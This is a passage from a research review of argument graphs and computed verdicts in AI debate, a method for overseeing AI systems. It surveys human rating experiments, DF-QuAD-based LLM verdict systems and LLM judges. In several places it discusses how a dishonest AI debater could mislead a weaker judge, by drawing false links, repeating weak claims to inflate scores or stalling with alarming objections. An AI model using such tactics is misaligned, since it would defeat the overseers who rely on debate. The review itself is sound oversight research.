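In a different group of experiments, people rate how strong each claim is, and researchers compare the ratings with principles from argumentation theory. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested 98 master's students in Belgrade who had never studied the subject. After a short tutorial on what arguments and attacks are, the students completed 16 tasks, each containing two to four short arguments, and rated every argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). 41 students read only the text, and the other 57 also saw a graph of the attacks.

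The table shows how often each group's ratings followed the principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Text only (%) | Text and graph (%) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments does not change how the others rank | 73.1 | 88.8 | 0.81 |
| Anonymity within a task | Arguments in matching positions in a graph get equal ratings | 71.5 | 91.4 | 1.19 |
| Anonymity between tasks | Two graphs of the same shape get the same pattern of ratings, whatever their subject | 24.9 | 63.5 | 1.37 |
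| Void precedence | An argument that nothing attacks beats any argument under attack | 47.3 | 73.0 | 0.88 |
| Maximality | An argument that nothing attacks gets the top rating | 38.8 | 57.2 | 0.70 |

These are large effects, and the graph group did better on all 44 comparisons, 27 of them significantly. However, readers can follow the principles without judging correctly. Anonymity requires readers to ignore what the arguments are about, but a judge has to tell true claims from false ones. In one of the tasks, a man called Ichiro says that the tennis association should give young players more money, and no other argument attacks this. Maximality requires readers to give his argument the top rating even if they disagree with him. Only 21 per cent of the graph group gave the top rating to both of the unattacked arguments in that task, and Vesic and colleagues suspect that the principle is too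 strong.

In the footbridge debate, void precedence would rank the unanswered remark about foot traffic above the engineer's inspection. A judge who followed it would be more consistent but easier to mislead. Independence is easier to defend, since an irrelevant remark should not change a verdict. But if the graph left out a real connection between two claims, a judge who treated them as unconnected would be wrong.

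The graph may also have helped by giving participants the researchers' interpretation of the arguments. One task concerns a painter's marriages. Two historians cite the painter's letters as evidence that he had only one wife, and a man called Roger says that the painter had several. The researchers drew the historians' claims as attacks on Roger's, with no attack in return, because the historians gave reasons and seemed more trustworthy. Someone who read only the text could reasonably see the disagreement as mutual and rate the arguments differently, whereas participants with the graph saw it drawn as one-sided. This helps when the person drawing the graph is impartial and correct, but it also means that readers adopt that person's judgements.

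People often agree with the formal rules without any diagram. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, presented arguments in plain English and found that most evaluations matched the theory. The exceptions seem to have come from what participants already knew about the subject. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, also found that personal knowledge affected people's decisions. Someone who uses relevant knowledge to reject a bad argument is judging well, even if the decision departs from the formal rules.

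### When the graph made no difference

The benefit of the graph largely disappeared in a bigger experiment. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) preregistered their predictions and recruited 1,048 people in Britain and the United States. They mainly studied reinstatement, the principle that a claim should recover when its only attacker is defeated, as it does under Dung's basic rule.

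In one version, argument A is that it will not rain today. Argument B is that it will, because there are clouds. Argument C is that these are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. Under reinstatement, A should rank above B, and C at least as high as A, because C defeats B. Only 10.3 to 16.5 per cent of participants, depending on the group, rated the arguments this way, and the graph had no significant effect. In the rain scenario, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were almost identical with and without the graph.

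| Argument | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| A: no rain today | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| B: clouds, so rain | 3.16 | 3.17 |
| C: cumulus, so no rain | 4.14 | 4.12 |

Participants may have given A low ratings because they judged how well each speaker argued rather than whether it would rain. A is a bare assertion, whereas B and C give reasons. The experiment was also limited because each person saw only one scenario, spent an average of 100 seconds on the study and received no tutorial, and because a technical error left the groups very unequal in size. Petrović and colleagues think readers may need instruction before a graph helps them.

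Later work partly supports this explanation. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (*Artificial Intelligence*, February 2026) reports two experiments. A short tutorial improved compliance with several principles. The graph's benefit partly replicated for the original principles but did not extend to new ones, including reinstatement. Participants who were not given a graph complied better when they drew one themselves. This fits the classroom results, but drawing a graph would take up a judge's time.

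Difficulty with reinstatement matters for debate because the result at the bottom of a claim tree has to affect the claims above it. In the footbridge table, B's point about the piers matters only because it reinstates the objection about the flood. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, the last dispute decided the whole debate, so the judge didn't have to trace its effect on earlier claims. A judge who reads a graph and decides freely has to work back up the tree, which many people may not do.

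Readers may understand arguments better when they see them one at a time. In earlier experiments that Polberg and Hunter review, belief in a claim fell when another argument defeated it and partly recovered when a third argument defended it. Petrović and colleagues note that participants in those experiments saw the arguments one at a time, whereas their own saw all three at once. A transcript also presents each reply after the claim it answers, while a finished graph shows everything together. These studies did not test whether this gives transcripts an advantage.

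### Which formula people resemble

Other researchers take the graph as given and ask which semantics best predicts how people evaluate it. *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) found that a semantics called CF2 predicted people's judgements better than preferred semantics did, at least for arguments on one theme. Preferred semantics is the permissive version of Dung's rule. CF2 differs from it mainly in how it handles rings of arguments in which each attacks the next.

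Cramer and Guillaume's next study, reported in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019), used larger graphs. They asked 61 undergraduates to accept, reject or leave undecided each argument in twelve graphs of three to eight arguments. The students saw the arguments as text and as a diagram, and discussed them in groups. CF2 and grounded semantics, the cautious version of Dung's rule, predicted the students' answers best. Cramer and Guillaume found that some students used a relatively simple strategy, which grounded semantics predicted very well.

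Every student saw the diagram, so the study cannot show whether it helped. A formula that predicts people's judgements well may still be incorrect, since it could match them by reproducing their mistakes. The finding does suggest that judges who reason in the simpler way would leave two claims undecided when they plainly contradict each other. This fits Bowman's standard of reporting 50 per cent, but not a training method that requires a winner every time.

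### From students to debate judges

Nobody was trying to mislead these readers, and that is the most important way they differ from a debate judge. Researchers chose the claims and drew the links as accurately as they could. In a debate, one side may be defending a falsehood, and if the debaters write the graph themselves, that side draws some of the links. The graph group in Belgrade may have followed the principles better partly because they could trust the diagram. A judge who trusted a dishonest debater's links as much could do worse than one who read only the prose. Better memory does not protect against this, because the judge would also remember the false claims better.

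Dwyer and colleagues gave students ten minutes to read 30 claims, and the students' comprehension was barely better than guessing. OpenAI hoped a judge would need about ten minutes for a whole debate. The formal experiments used no more than eight arguments at a time. A single round under OpenAI's rules is about that size, but a long debate is much larger if the judge has to read all of it. Ought, a research organisation, tried to avoid this problem by asking people to judge single steps of an argument.

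Participants in the formal experiments often departed from the rules because they knew something about the subject. A layperson judging a physics question knows little about the subject and would probably rely more on the graph's links. This would help when the links are right, but the judge would have few ways of noticing when they are wrong.

A graph seems most likely to help a judge find a point the debaters left unanswered, even if it does not help the judge understand the whole argument. None of these reading experiments tested this. People's difficulties with graphs may also be weak evidence about language models, which read a serialized graph as text and do not have to look back and forth between a page and a diagram.

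## Turning language-model debates into computed verdicts

Several research groups have built systems that compute the verdict with a formula, so nobody has to read the argument graph. Most of these systems follow the same steps. One or more language models write short arguments about a claim. Each argument is labeled as support or attack and given a base score between 0 and 1 for how strong it looks before any replies are counted. A formula called an argumentation semantics then works up from the bottom of the claim tree, adjusting each argument's score for its own supporters and attackers. The claim at the top is accepted as true if its final score is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

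A judge may struggle to explain their overall impression of a transcript, whereas a calculation leaves a record that anyone can check, correcting any entry they disagree with. But the verdict can be no better than its inputs, and in these systems a language model supplies nearly all of them.

### How the formula works

The usual choice of semantics is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the attackers of a claim into one number and all its supporters into another. Arguments with strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ combine to

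F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

or to 0 if there are none. A single argument keeps its own strength, and two arguments of 0.6 combine to 0.84. The same expression gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Extra arguments can therefore raise the total but never lower it, which makes repeating weak claims tempting.

The rule then compares the combined attack, a, with the combined support, s. A claim with base score b ends with a strength of

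- b − b(a − s) if the attack is at least as strong as the support, or
- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the support is stronger.

When attacks outweigh support, the claim loses a share of its strength, and when support outweighs attacks, it gains a share of the difference between its strength and 1.

Suppose the top claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter of 0.6 and one attacker of 0.8. The attack is ahead by 0.2, so the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the verdict is "false". Now someone adds a rebuttal of 0.5 against the attacker. Nothing attacks the rebuttal, so the attacker falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The support is now ahead by 0.2, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the verdict changes to "true". Under Dung's basic rule, the unanswered rebuttal would have eliminated the attacker instead of halving its strength.

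This gradual approach does not solve the problem with the footbridge debate. A scorer who sides with B might give 0.9 to both the flood and the piers, and 0.5 to A's reply that the water never reached the steel. The same scorer might give 0.8 to the inspection and 0.1 to the sixty years of foot traffic. B's points then lower the inspection's score from 0.8 to about 0.12. Yet if the top claim starts at 0.5, it ends at 0.60 and the bridge reopens, because weakening a claim's supporters can never push it below its base score. A direct attack on the top claim, also scored at 0.9, would have lowered it to 0.15.

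### Who writes the arguments

In a debate, the two sides want different verdicts. The systems that compute verdicts mostly do without opponents of that kind.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025) uses a single model to argue both sides of a claim. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it can find nothing convincing. It then gives each argument a percentage score. In a two-layer version, each of these arguments gets one argument supporting it and one attacking it, which makes seven claims including the original.

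*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses three small open models, which makes the arguments more varied but no more adversarial. Each model builds its own tree, with up to three arguments about each claim, and chooses whether they support or attack it. No model has access to the others' trees. The system then merges the trees, and a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, sets the base scores.

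*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model to write both sides, but it scores the arguments differently. A judge model compares every supporting argument for a claim with every attacking argument and picks the more persuasive of each pair. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns these results into a rating θ for each argument, chosen so that argument A beats argument B with probability θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B). The system averages this rating with an ordinary base score and then applies a rule very close to DF-QuAD.

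*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real exchange. Three copies of one model act as experts. Each proposes an answer, and they then support or attack the reasoning behind the answers. Another copy, the orchestrator, sets the base scores. Every proposed answer gets its own tree, and the answer with the strongest top claim wins. The experts can disagree sincerely, but none gains anything by winning.

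Debate relies on each side's incentive to expose the other's errors, and that incentive is missing when one model writes both sides. If the model has learned a common misconception, it may write a good argument for the misconception and a weak one against it, and the formula will carry that imbalance into the verdict.

### Whether the verdicts are more accurate

Three of the four systems were evaluated on the same test. Freedman and colleagues turned existing question sets into statements, half of them true, and used 500 from each of three areas: common misconceptions, general knowledge that requires several steps of reasoning, and medical exams. They compared their trees with asking the model directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o mini with one-layer trees.

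| Method | Misconceptions (%) | General knowledge (%) | Medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78 | 77 | 74 |
| Chain of thought | 79 | 75 | 72 |
| Tree, top claim fixed at 0.5 | 74 | 66 | 62 |
| Tree, model scores the top claim | 81 | 74 | 71 |

When the top claim starts at 0.5, only the arguments decide the verdict. In a one-layer tree, the argument with the higher score wins. This method made GPT-4o mini 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate than asking it the question directly. Accuracy mostly recovered when the model also scored the top claim, but that score is the model's own opinion of the answer, which the calculation was supposed to replace. It also strongly affects the verdict. A claim that starts at 0.8 falls below 0.5 only if the combined attack exceeds the combined support by more than 0.375.

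Freedman and colleagues claim only that their method performs about as well as the alternatives, and their results support this. At least one of their four kinds of tree beat all three baselines in 6 of 22 combinations of model and subject. On the medical claims, the larger GPT-4o scored 85 per cent when asked directly and at most 83 per cent with a tree. Since the method does not reliably improve verdicts, its benefit has to come from letting people inspect and contest them. The method did worse still at predicting the outcomes of real debates, where Han and colleagues measured its accuracy at about 65 per cent, against 74 per cent for a model that read the debate directly.

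Ng and colleagues report larger gains, but these too depend heavily on how the top claim is scored. With that claim fixed at 0.5, their one-layer trees scored 71.5, 69.5 and 58.0 per cent on the three subjects. A majority vote of the same three small models scored 72.4, 64.2 and 57.0. Letting GPT-4o mini score the top claim as well added about 13 points on average, for 83.7, 79.7 and 71.5 per cent. GPT-4o mini alone scored 80.2, 79.4 and 76.0. The smaller models' arguments therefore seem to have helped it with misconceptions and hurt it on medicine, where the smaller models were weaker.

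They also tested free-text debate on the same claims. Two of the small models argued for three rounds, and GPT-4o mini judged the transcript. For each of the three pairs of models and each subject, they tried four arrangements of which model spoke first and which defended the truth. The one-layer trees beat the best of these arrangements in six of the nine cases. The comparison favours debate, because nobody can put the better debater on the true side without already knowing the answer. When Llama and Phi debated misconceptions, accuracy ranged from 59.4 to 84.2 per cent depending on the arrangement, compared with 81.8 per cent for their tree.

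This comes close to the missing comparison between prose and structure, but more than the format differed. The models responded to each other in the debates but worked separately on the trees. GPT-4o mini also made its own assessment of the top claim before the formula ran. It had more knowledge than the debaters, whereas a test of scalable oversight needs a judge with less. In 30 of the 36 arrangements, it was less accurate after reading a debate than when it answered alone.

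The same problem affects the results for ART. Wadhwa and colleagues had models of various sizes write arguments and a large one, Llama 3.3 70B, judge them. When a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the arguments, ART scored 63.6 per cent on medicine, 71.4 on general knowledge and 75.6 on misconceptions. Their version of Freedman and colleagues' method, with the same writer and judge, scored 62.9, 64.4 and 67.8, so the pairwise contests appear to produce better base scores. But the large model scored 76.0, 81.0 and 81.6 when asked directly, without the arguments, and no tree in their main results reached those figures.

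Jin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using GPT-4o mini in every role. On seven benchmarks, they compared ARGORA with single answers and with majority votes of three answers. It beat the best of these baselines on four benchmarks, tied on one and fell slightly short on two. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, the source of the misconceptions test, where ARGORA scored 88.2 per cent and the best baseline scored 82.6. The other gains were at most 3.2 points, which amounts to eight questions on a set of 250 murder mysteries. ARGORA also uses more computation than a vote, because its experts write and criticise arguments as well as answering.

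A better test of the calculation itself compares the answer that started with the highest base score to the answer that won after the formula counted the arguments. When the experts disagreed, the calculation corrected more answers than it spoiled on six of the seven benchmarks. This is the best evidence from any of the four systems that adding up the arguments improves a verdict, although the main results give only the direction of the effect, not its size.

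Rebuttals decided the worked example, but they did surprisingly little to improve accuracy in experiments. When the model scored the top claim, adding a second layer of arguments to Freedman and colleagues' trees never changed accuracy by more than 3 points, and lowered it more often than it raised it. Ng and colleagues found an average gain of 0.9 points with a scored top claim and a loss of 1.2 without one. The losses were much larger in ART. With Llama 3.3 70B as both writer and judge, a second layer reduced accuracy from 69.0 to 56.0 per cent on medicine and from 75.8 to 58.2 per cent on general knowledge. These results are discouraging for debate, which relies on replies to replies, but one model answering itself on request may produce worse rebuttals than an opponent would.

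None of these experiments paired strong debaters with a weak scorer, which is the situation debate is meant for. A weak scorer might gain more from the arguments because it knows less to begin with, but it might also give the wrong scores to arguments it does not understand.

### What the model still decides

A computed verdict can still depend a lot on the model's judgement, as an example from Freedman and colleagues shows. When asked directly whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model answered that the claim was false. It then generated a supporting argument that the works were once controversial, which it scored at 0.85, and an attacking argument, scored at 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so the verdict changed to "true".

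If they used DF-QuAD here, as in their main experiments, those numbers imply that the claim started at about 0.71 and the arguments raised it by only 0.04. So the model's own estimate had already put the claim well above the threshold, even though its direct answer had been "false". Someone who read only the two arguments would misunderstand what decided the verdict.

The attack is also odd because it begins "Without access to precise historical records", which sounds more like an admission of ignorance than a reason to think the claim false. When the system asks the model for an attack, it labels whatever the model writes as an attack and adds it to the tree. A low base score can limit the effect of a bad label, but this argument's base score was 0.70.

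The formula cannot detect a wrong label. In the worked example, before the rebuttal is added, relabelling the attacker of 0.8 as a supporter would raise the top claim from 0.4 to 0.96. Errors in the base scores usually do less damage, but a small one can change a close verdict. If the top claim starts at 0.5 and has a supporter of 0.60, an attacker defeats it at 0.61 but not at 0.59. A language model probably cannot rate how compelling an argument is with that much precision.

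A single base score also has to reflect several qualities of an argument. Freedman and colleagues' scoring instructions cover both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim above it. A true but barely relevant argument and a highly relevant but probably false one could each get 0.5, and the formula would treat them identically. In ART, the judge picks the more persuasive argument, so eloquence can influence the scores even if nobody reads the finished tree as prose.

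Debaters can also exploit repetition, because DF-QuAD treats each argument as a separate reason. Three versions of one point count three times unless someone removes the duplicates. ARGORA discards an argument if a language model's numerical representation of its meaning is too close to that of an argument already in the tree. Ng and colleagues tried merging similar arguments in the same way, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points. Both methods use a similarity threshold to judge whether two arguments make the same point.

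### Inspecting and contesting a verdict

The clearest advantage of these systems is that people can see how the last step works and change its result. A chain of thought may give reasons that had little to do with the model's answer, whereas the scores and links in these systems determine the verdict. But the tree doesn't show why the model gave an argument a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make a verdict contestable, and prove that DF-QuAD has both. An argument counts in favour of the top claim if the path between them contains an even number of attack links, as with the rebuttal in the worked example, which attacks an attacker. The first property is that raising the base score of such an argument can never lower the top claim's final score, and the second is that adding such an argument can never lower it. For arguments that count against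 the top claim, neither change can ever raise its score. A user who objects to a chatbot's reasoning in conversation has no comparable guarantee that the objection will push the answer in the right direction.

The guarantee still allows a correction to have no effect. For instance, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, strengthening the others changes nothing. Another semantics, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of both properties.

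In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rejected a true claim because of an attack scored at 0.9. A user who noticed a fallacy in the attack could change the verdict to "true" by lowering that score to 0.5. But lowering the score of a sound argument would have the same effect under the formula, so whether contestability improves a verdict depends on the user's judgment.

Jin and colleagues use the graph to find which arguments mattered. They delete one link, run the formula again and measure how much the top claim's value changes. In the worked example with the rebuttal in place, that value is 0.6. Deleting the supporter's link lowers it to 0.3, deleting the rebuttal's link lowers it to 0.4, and deleting the attacker's link raises it to 0.8. The supporter therefore has the most influence, and a reviewer with little time should check it first. This would help in a long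 debate, where nobody could examine every claim with the same care.

They also use these deletions in a less convincing way. The orchestrator reads the proposed answers and a shortened transcript, without the graph or its scores, and produces its own verdict. If this differs from the computed verdict and the orchestrator's confidence is high enough, the system looks for a single link whose removal would make the graph agree with the orchestrator. It then adopts the orchestrator's answer if the improvement in agreement outweighs the disturbance to the graph. An overall impression can therefore override the calculation that replaced it. The deleted link may also belong to a good argument, because the system chose it for its effect on the verdict. With DF-QuAD, the override changed accuracy by no more than half a point on any benchmark.

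It is unknown whether people benefit from any of this. Jin and colleagues plan to test in later work whether the explanations help users, and Freedman and colleagues also plan human evaluation. The students struggled to trace reinstatement through three arguments, so a reviewer may not find the important error in a tree.

### Surviving attack and being true

Even if every label and score is reasonable, the formula measures how well a claim survived the attacks that someone made, and a false claim can survive if nobody thought of the right one. In the worked example, one extra argument raised the top claim's score from 0.4 to 0.6, but the facts the claim describes did not change. A graph also does not distinguish an objection that nobody could answer from one that nobody had time to answer.

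*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of debate that shows this difference. The model describes the world as a long list of features, some of which determine the true answer to a question. Debaters take turns revealing features, and the judge updates their belief after each one. A debate promotes truth if it leads to the true answer when both sides play their best.

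They prove that this happens if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features. With even one turn fewer, the worst possible error can occur. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions hold. The honest debater has to reveal all ten, while the dishonest one can talk about something else. A dishonest debater can also raise a problem that is alarming but has a simple explanation, which forces the honest debater to use a turn explaining it. If the debate ends before then, a graph of it would show the problem as an undefeated attack.

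Kovařík and Carey judged the literature on argumentation frameworks, the kind of graph that Dung introduced, to be less relevant to AI debate for two reasons. It focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, which allows claims to be retracted. It also takes the language of the debate and the structure of the arguments as given, whereas they wanted to study how arguments relate to an underlying model of the world.

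The first reason seems the weaker one. In non-monotonic reasoning, a new argument can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. A judge needs to reason this way during a debate, as in the worked example, where the rebuttal reverses the verdict. But the judge can revise a conclusion without the debaters being allowed to take back what they said, so a debate could hold each side to its statements and still use one of these formulas to compute the result.

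Their second reason is stronger. Dung's definitions don't depend on whether a claim is true, so no theorem about which claims stand can show that the true ones will. Language models now supply the structure that the older theory took as given, and base scores connect each claim to the world, at least indirectly. Researchers can measure that connection by testing the verdicts against known answers, as all four groups did. But the tests suggest that the connection is only as good as the scorer's knowledge, and debate is meant for questions that go beyond what the judge knows.

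Both sides of this disagreement would use graphs. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling debates with a Bayesian network, a graph that represents how the probability of one fact depends on others. Its links would describe dependencies in the world instead of one speaker's objection to another. They note that such networks require a lot of computation and are hard to obtain, which may explain why the systems built since then instead ask a language model how convincing each argument is.

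## Language-model judges reading graphs and prose

A language model can also read a serialized graph and give the verdict itself, without a formula. Han and colleagues ran the closest test of whether this helps, comparing several ways of reaching a verdict on 2,186 yes-or-no cases from six collections of debates. At best, a model that read the arguments as a graph was about 1 percentage point more accurate than one that read them as plain text. With fewer arguments to read, it was slightly less accurate.

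### The same arguments as text and as a graph

In most of the cases, the judge has to decide who won a debate or what a discussion led to. For some, the question is whether a reply changed the mind of the person who started an online thread, whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court, or whether Wikipedia's editors chose to delete an article. Others come from a debating website, a Chinese collection of debates, and live debates in which the side that gains more audience support wins. Han and colleagues removed votes and announcements of the winner from the transcripts.

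For depth one, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each debate and wrote one argument from each speaker's point of view, marking it as supporting or attacking the proposed outcome. For depth two, it added two arguments per speaker, one supporting a depth-one argument and one attacking a depth-one argument. A debate with four speakers therefore has four arguments at depth one and twelve in total at depth two. The same model then acted as judge. The table compares its accuracy with that of two other methods, a version of the DF-QuAD formula and the older method by Freedman and colleagues.

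| Source of the verdict | Depth one (%) | Depth two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reading the arguments as text | 75.07 | 73.92 |
| Model reading the graph | 74.84 | 75.07 |
| Formula | 78.32 | 78.41 |
| Freedman and colleagues' method | 65.69 | 64.64 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.38 per cent when it read the debate without generated arguments. With them, its score stayed within a point of that in both formats. It decided 25 more cases correctly with the graph than with the text at depth two, but 5 fewer at depth one. If a judge's true accuracy were 75 per cent, the accuracy measured on a sample of this size would be off by more than a point over a quarter of the time. Comparisons between judges are more precise because they all decided the same cases, but a small lead at depth two that disappears at depth one is weak evidence for graphs.

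Besides the links, the graph judge received scores for the arguments and links, and a prior probability that the proposed outcome was correct. The prior came from a different model, Perplexity Decider, which gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. On its own, Perplexity Decider was right in 76.99 per cent of cases. The graph judge would have been right more often if it had followed the prior and ignored everything else, so it seems to have used the extra information badly. The links may not have contributed to its 1.15-point lead over the text judge at depth two.

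The formula used the same information better, but it also relied on the prior. When the top claim started at a neutral 0.5 instead, accuracy at depth two fell by 3.66 points to 74.75 per cent, slightly below the graph judge. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the prior, accuracy was 75.30 per cent. Most of the formula's lead over the two reading judges therefore came from the prior, which a second model supplied. The arguments also helped, since the formula was right in 31 more cases than the prior alone. The formula helped most when Perplexity Decider was unsure. Where that model was at least 80 per cent confident in its answer, the formula corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

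Han and colleagues also improved accuracy by scoring arguments and links separately, where Freedman and colleagues used one score for both. Going back to a single score lowered accuracy by 1.69 points, and removing the prior as well lowered it to 72.37 per cent. That reduced version scored arguments in much the same way as Freedman and colleagues' method but was almost 8 points more accurate. The main remaining difference is that its arguments came from the viewpoints of the actual speakers, whereas the older method asks a model for arguments on each side. In these experiments, the source of the arguments affected accuracy far more than whether the judge saw the links between them.

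These results are limited evidence about overseeing AI systems, because the labels mostly record who won, not who was right. In one live debate, on accepting performance-enhancing drugs in competitive sports, the side in favour gained 19 points of audience support and the other side lost 4. Perplexity Decider had given the winning side a probability of only 0.385, and the formula raised this to 0.526, just enough for a correct verdict. Without the links from two rebuttals, the result would have been 0.492. The rebuttals questioned whether the opponents' emotional anecdotes proved anything and whether they would win over undecided voters. The second point helps predict an audience's reaction but has no bearing on whether sport should allow drugs.

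The Wikipedia discussions, which supply 500 of the 2,186 cases, also left almost no room for a graph to help the judge. The model was already right in 97.4 per cent of these cases when it read the discussion directly.

### When the label is a fact

Han and colleagues also tested fact-checking, where the labels concern the truth of a claim. The evidence was five or ten web passages, some of which contradicted each other. A model identified the contradictions and drew each one as an attack by the more credible passage on the less credible one. Dung's cautious rule then determined which passages stood. The judge read every passage in full, along with the credibility scores and a list of the passages that stood, and gave its own verdict.

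In one case, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article under it attributed the tear to violent vomiting, as did a correction in another publication. Given only the passages, the model answered yes. The graph showed the article's text defeating its headline because the text had a higher credibility score. With this information, the model correctly answered no.

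The overall results were less consistent. On CONFACT, a collection of questions with conflicting sources, the judge scored 78.23 per cent from ten passages alone. Adding only the list of surviving passages lowered this to 76.72, adding only the credibility scores left it almost unchanged at 78.52, and adding both raised it to 80.33. Without the scores, the judge can see which passages lost but not why. This may explain the drop, although a difference this small could also be noise.

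On two other collections, AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench, adding both lowered accuracy slightly when the judge had ten passages. The rule accepted every passage in 82 per cent of the AVeriTeC cases and 94 per cent of the DeepFact-Bench cases, so the list usually added no information. Giving the judge the extra information only when the rule had rejected at least one passage raised accuracy from 78.0 to 80.5 per cent on AVeriTeC and from 83.0 to 84.0 per cent on DeepFact-Bench. On CONFACT, however, this selective version lost most of the gain.

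The formula lost its advantage on these tasks. With ten passages, Han and colleagues' own formula scored 69.51 per cent on CONFACT, about 11 points below the model that read the passages with both additions. On the other two collections, the formula at best tied with the selective version. A judge that reads a passage can use details that a single credibility number leaves out. This supports giving a model a little structure alongside the original text, at least when sources disagree.

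### Whether a model can find the links by itself

Marked links should help most when a judge would otherwise miss them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* gives some idea of how often judges do. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues gave four models the arguments from each debate without the links and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. They compared each ranking with one from QuAD, a forerunner of DF-QuAD. QuAD had access to the links and gave every argument a base score of 0.5.

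Nineteen of the debates were collections of arguments for and against a topic, mostly from the website DebatePedia, with an average of 13 arguments each. The other three, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, were the acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury discusses a murder trial.

Sanayei and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In some versions, the models also had to reason step by step and list the links before ranking the arguments. The list's F1 score combines the share of listed links that were right with the share of real links that the model found. A link counted only if the model correctly identified both arguments and whether the link was support or attack. The table gives averages over the four models.

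| Prompt | Ranking, DebatePedia | Ranking, *Twelve Angry Men* | Links (F1), DebatePedia | Links (F1), *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Three worked examples | 0.29 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Reasoning, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Reasoning, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Reasoning, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

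With a plain instruction, the models' rankings agreed little with the formula's. A prompt with reasoning and three worked examples raised agreement to a moderate 0.46 on DebatePedia. With the same prompt, agreement was lower for the two long acts of the play (0.33 and 0.28) than for the short one (0.43). Links were also harder to recover in the longer acts. Human readers likewise absorbed less of a larger argument in either format.

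Sanayei and colleagues note that the prompts that produced the best lists of links also produced the best rankings, and suggest that knowing the structure helps a model approach the formula's order. Their averages only partly support this. Adding one example to the reasoning prompt greatly improved the lists of links on both sources but barely changed the rankings. Some of that improvement may have come from learning the output format rather than from understanding the links better. Command R+, one of the four models, went from 0.09 with one example to 0.72 with three on DebatePedia, and on the play it produced no valid list with one example.

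They also shuffled the arguments, without changing which ones responded to which, to test how much Llama 3 70B relied on the order of the conversation. With reasoning and three examples, the model's correlation with the formula fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on *Twelve Angry Men*. In conversation, a reply usually comes soon after the claim it answers, and the model seems to have used that as a clue. Transcripts preserve this clue, which graphs have to replace with explicit links.

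All four models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Within the Llama family, larger models did better. But DeepSeek R1, a later model trained for step-by-step reasoning, only matched the best of the four on *Twelve Angry Men* and did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, partly because it often didn't follow the required output format. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the material in training, and the play is famous.

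A larger problem is that the benchmark is a formula, so a low correlation does not show that a model judged badly. One DebatePedia debate is about whether random sobriety tests deter drunk driving. Argument 5 cites a report from the Centers for Disease Control that alcohol-related crashes were 20 per cent lower in states with checkpoints. Argument 6 is that repeat offenders ignore such deterrents, and it quotes a writer who mocks campaigners against drunk driving. Because argument 6 attacks argument 5, QuAD lowers argument 5's score from 0.5 to 0.25. Nothing attacks argument 6, so its score stays at 0.5. A model that ranked argument 5 above argument 6 would have a lower correlation with QuAD's scores, though many careful judges would rank them the same way.

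The study therefore measures whether models can work out the structure of a debate and apply one rule to it. No model saw the marked links, so the study cannot show how much they would have helped.

### How to write a graph down

Whoever writes out a graph as text must choose how to order the claims, even when the graph has no order, how to name them, and how to describe the links between them. *Talk like a Graph* (2023), an early study, found that language models did poorly on basic graph problems and that their performance depended significantly on how the researchers had written out the graph.

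*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) summarises later research on the order in which a graph's links are listed. Models did worse with a random order than with one that followed the graph systematically. A depth-first list follows one branch to its end before starting the next. A breadth-first list gives everything one step from the starting point, then everything two steps away, and so on. The breadth-first order worked better for questions about a small part of the graph, and the depth-first order for questions that involved more of it.

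The footbridge table is depth-first. It follows the chain from the inspection through the flood, the water level and the piers before listing the sixty years of foot traffic. A breadth-first version with the same claims and links would put the inspection and the foot traffic together at the top and the piers last. If the findings carry over to arguments, the depth-first list should suit a judge who has to work out how the point about the piers affects the top claim, and the breadth-first list should make it easier to see how many reasons A gave.

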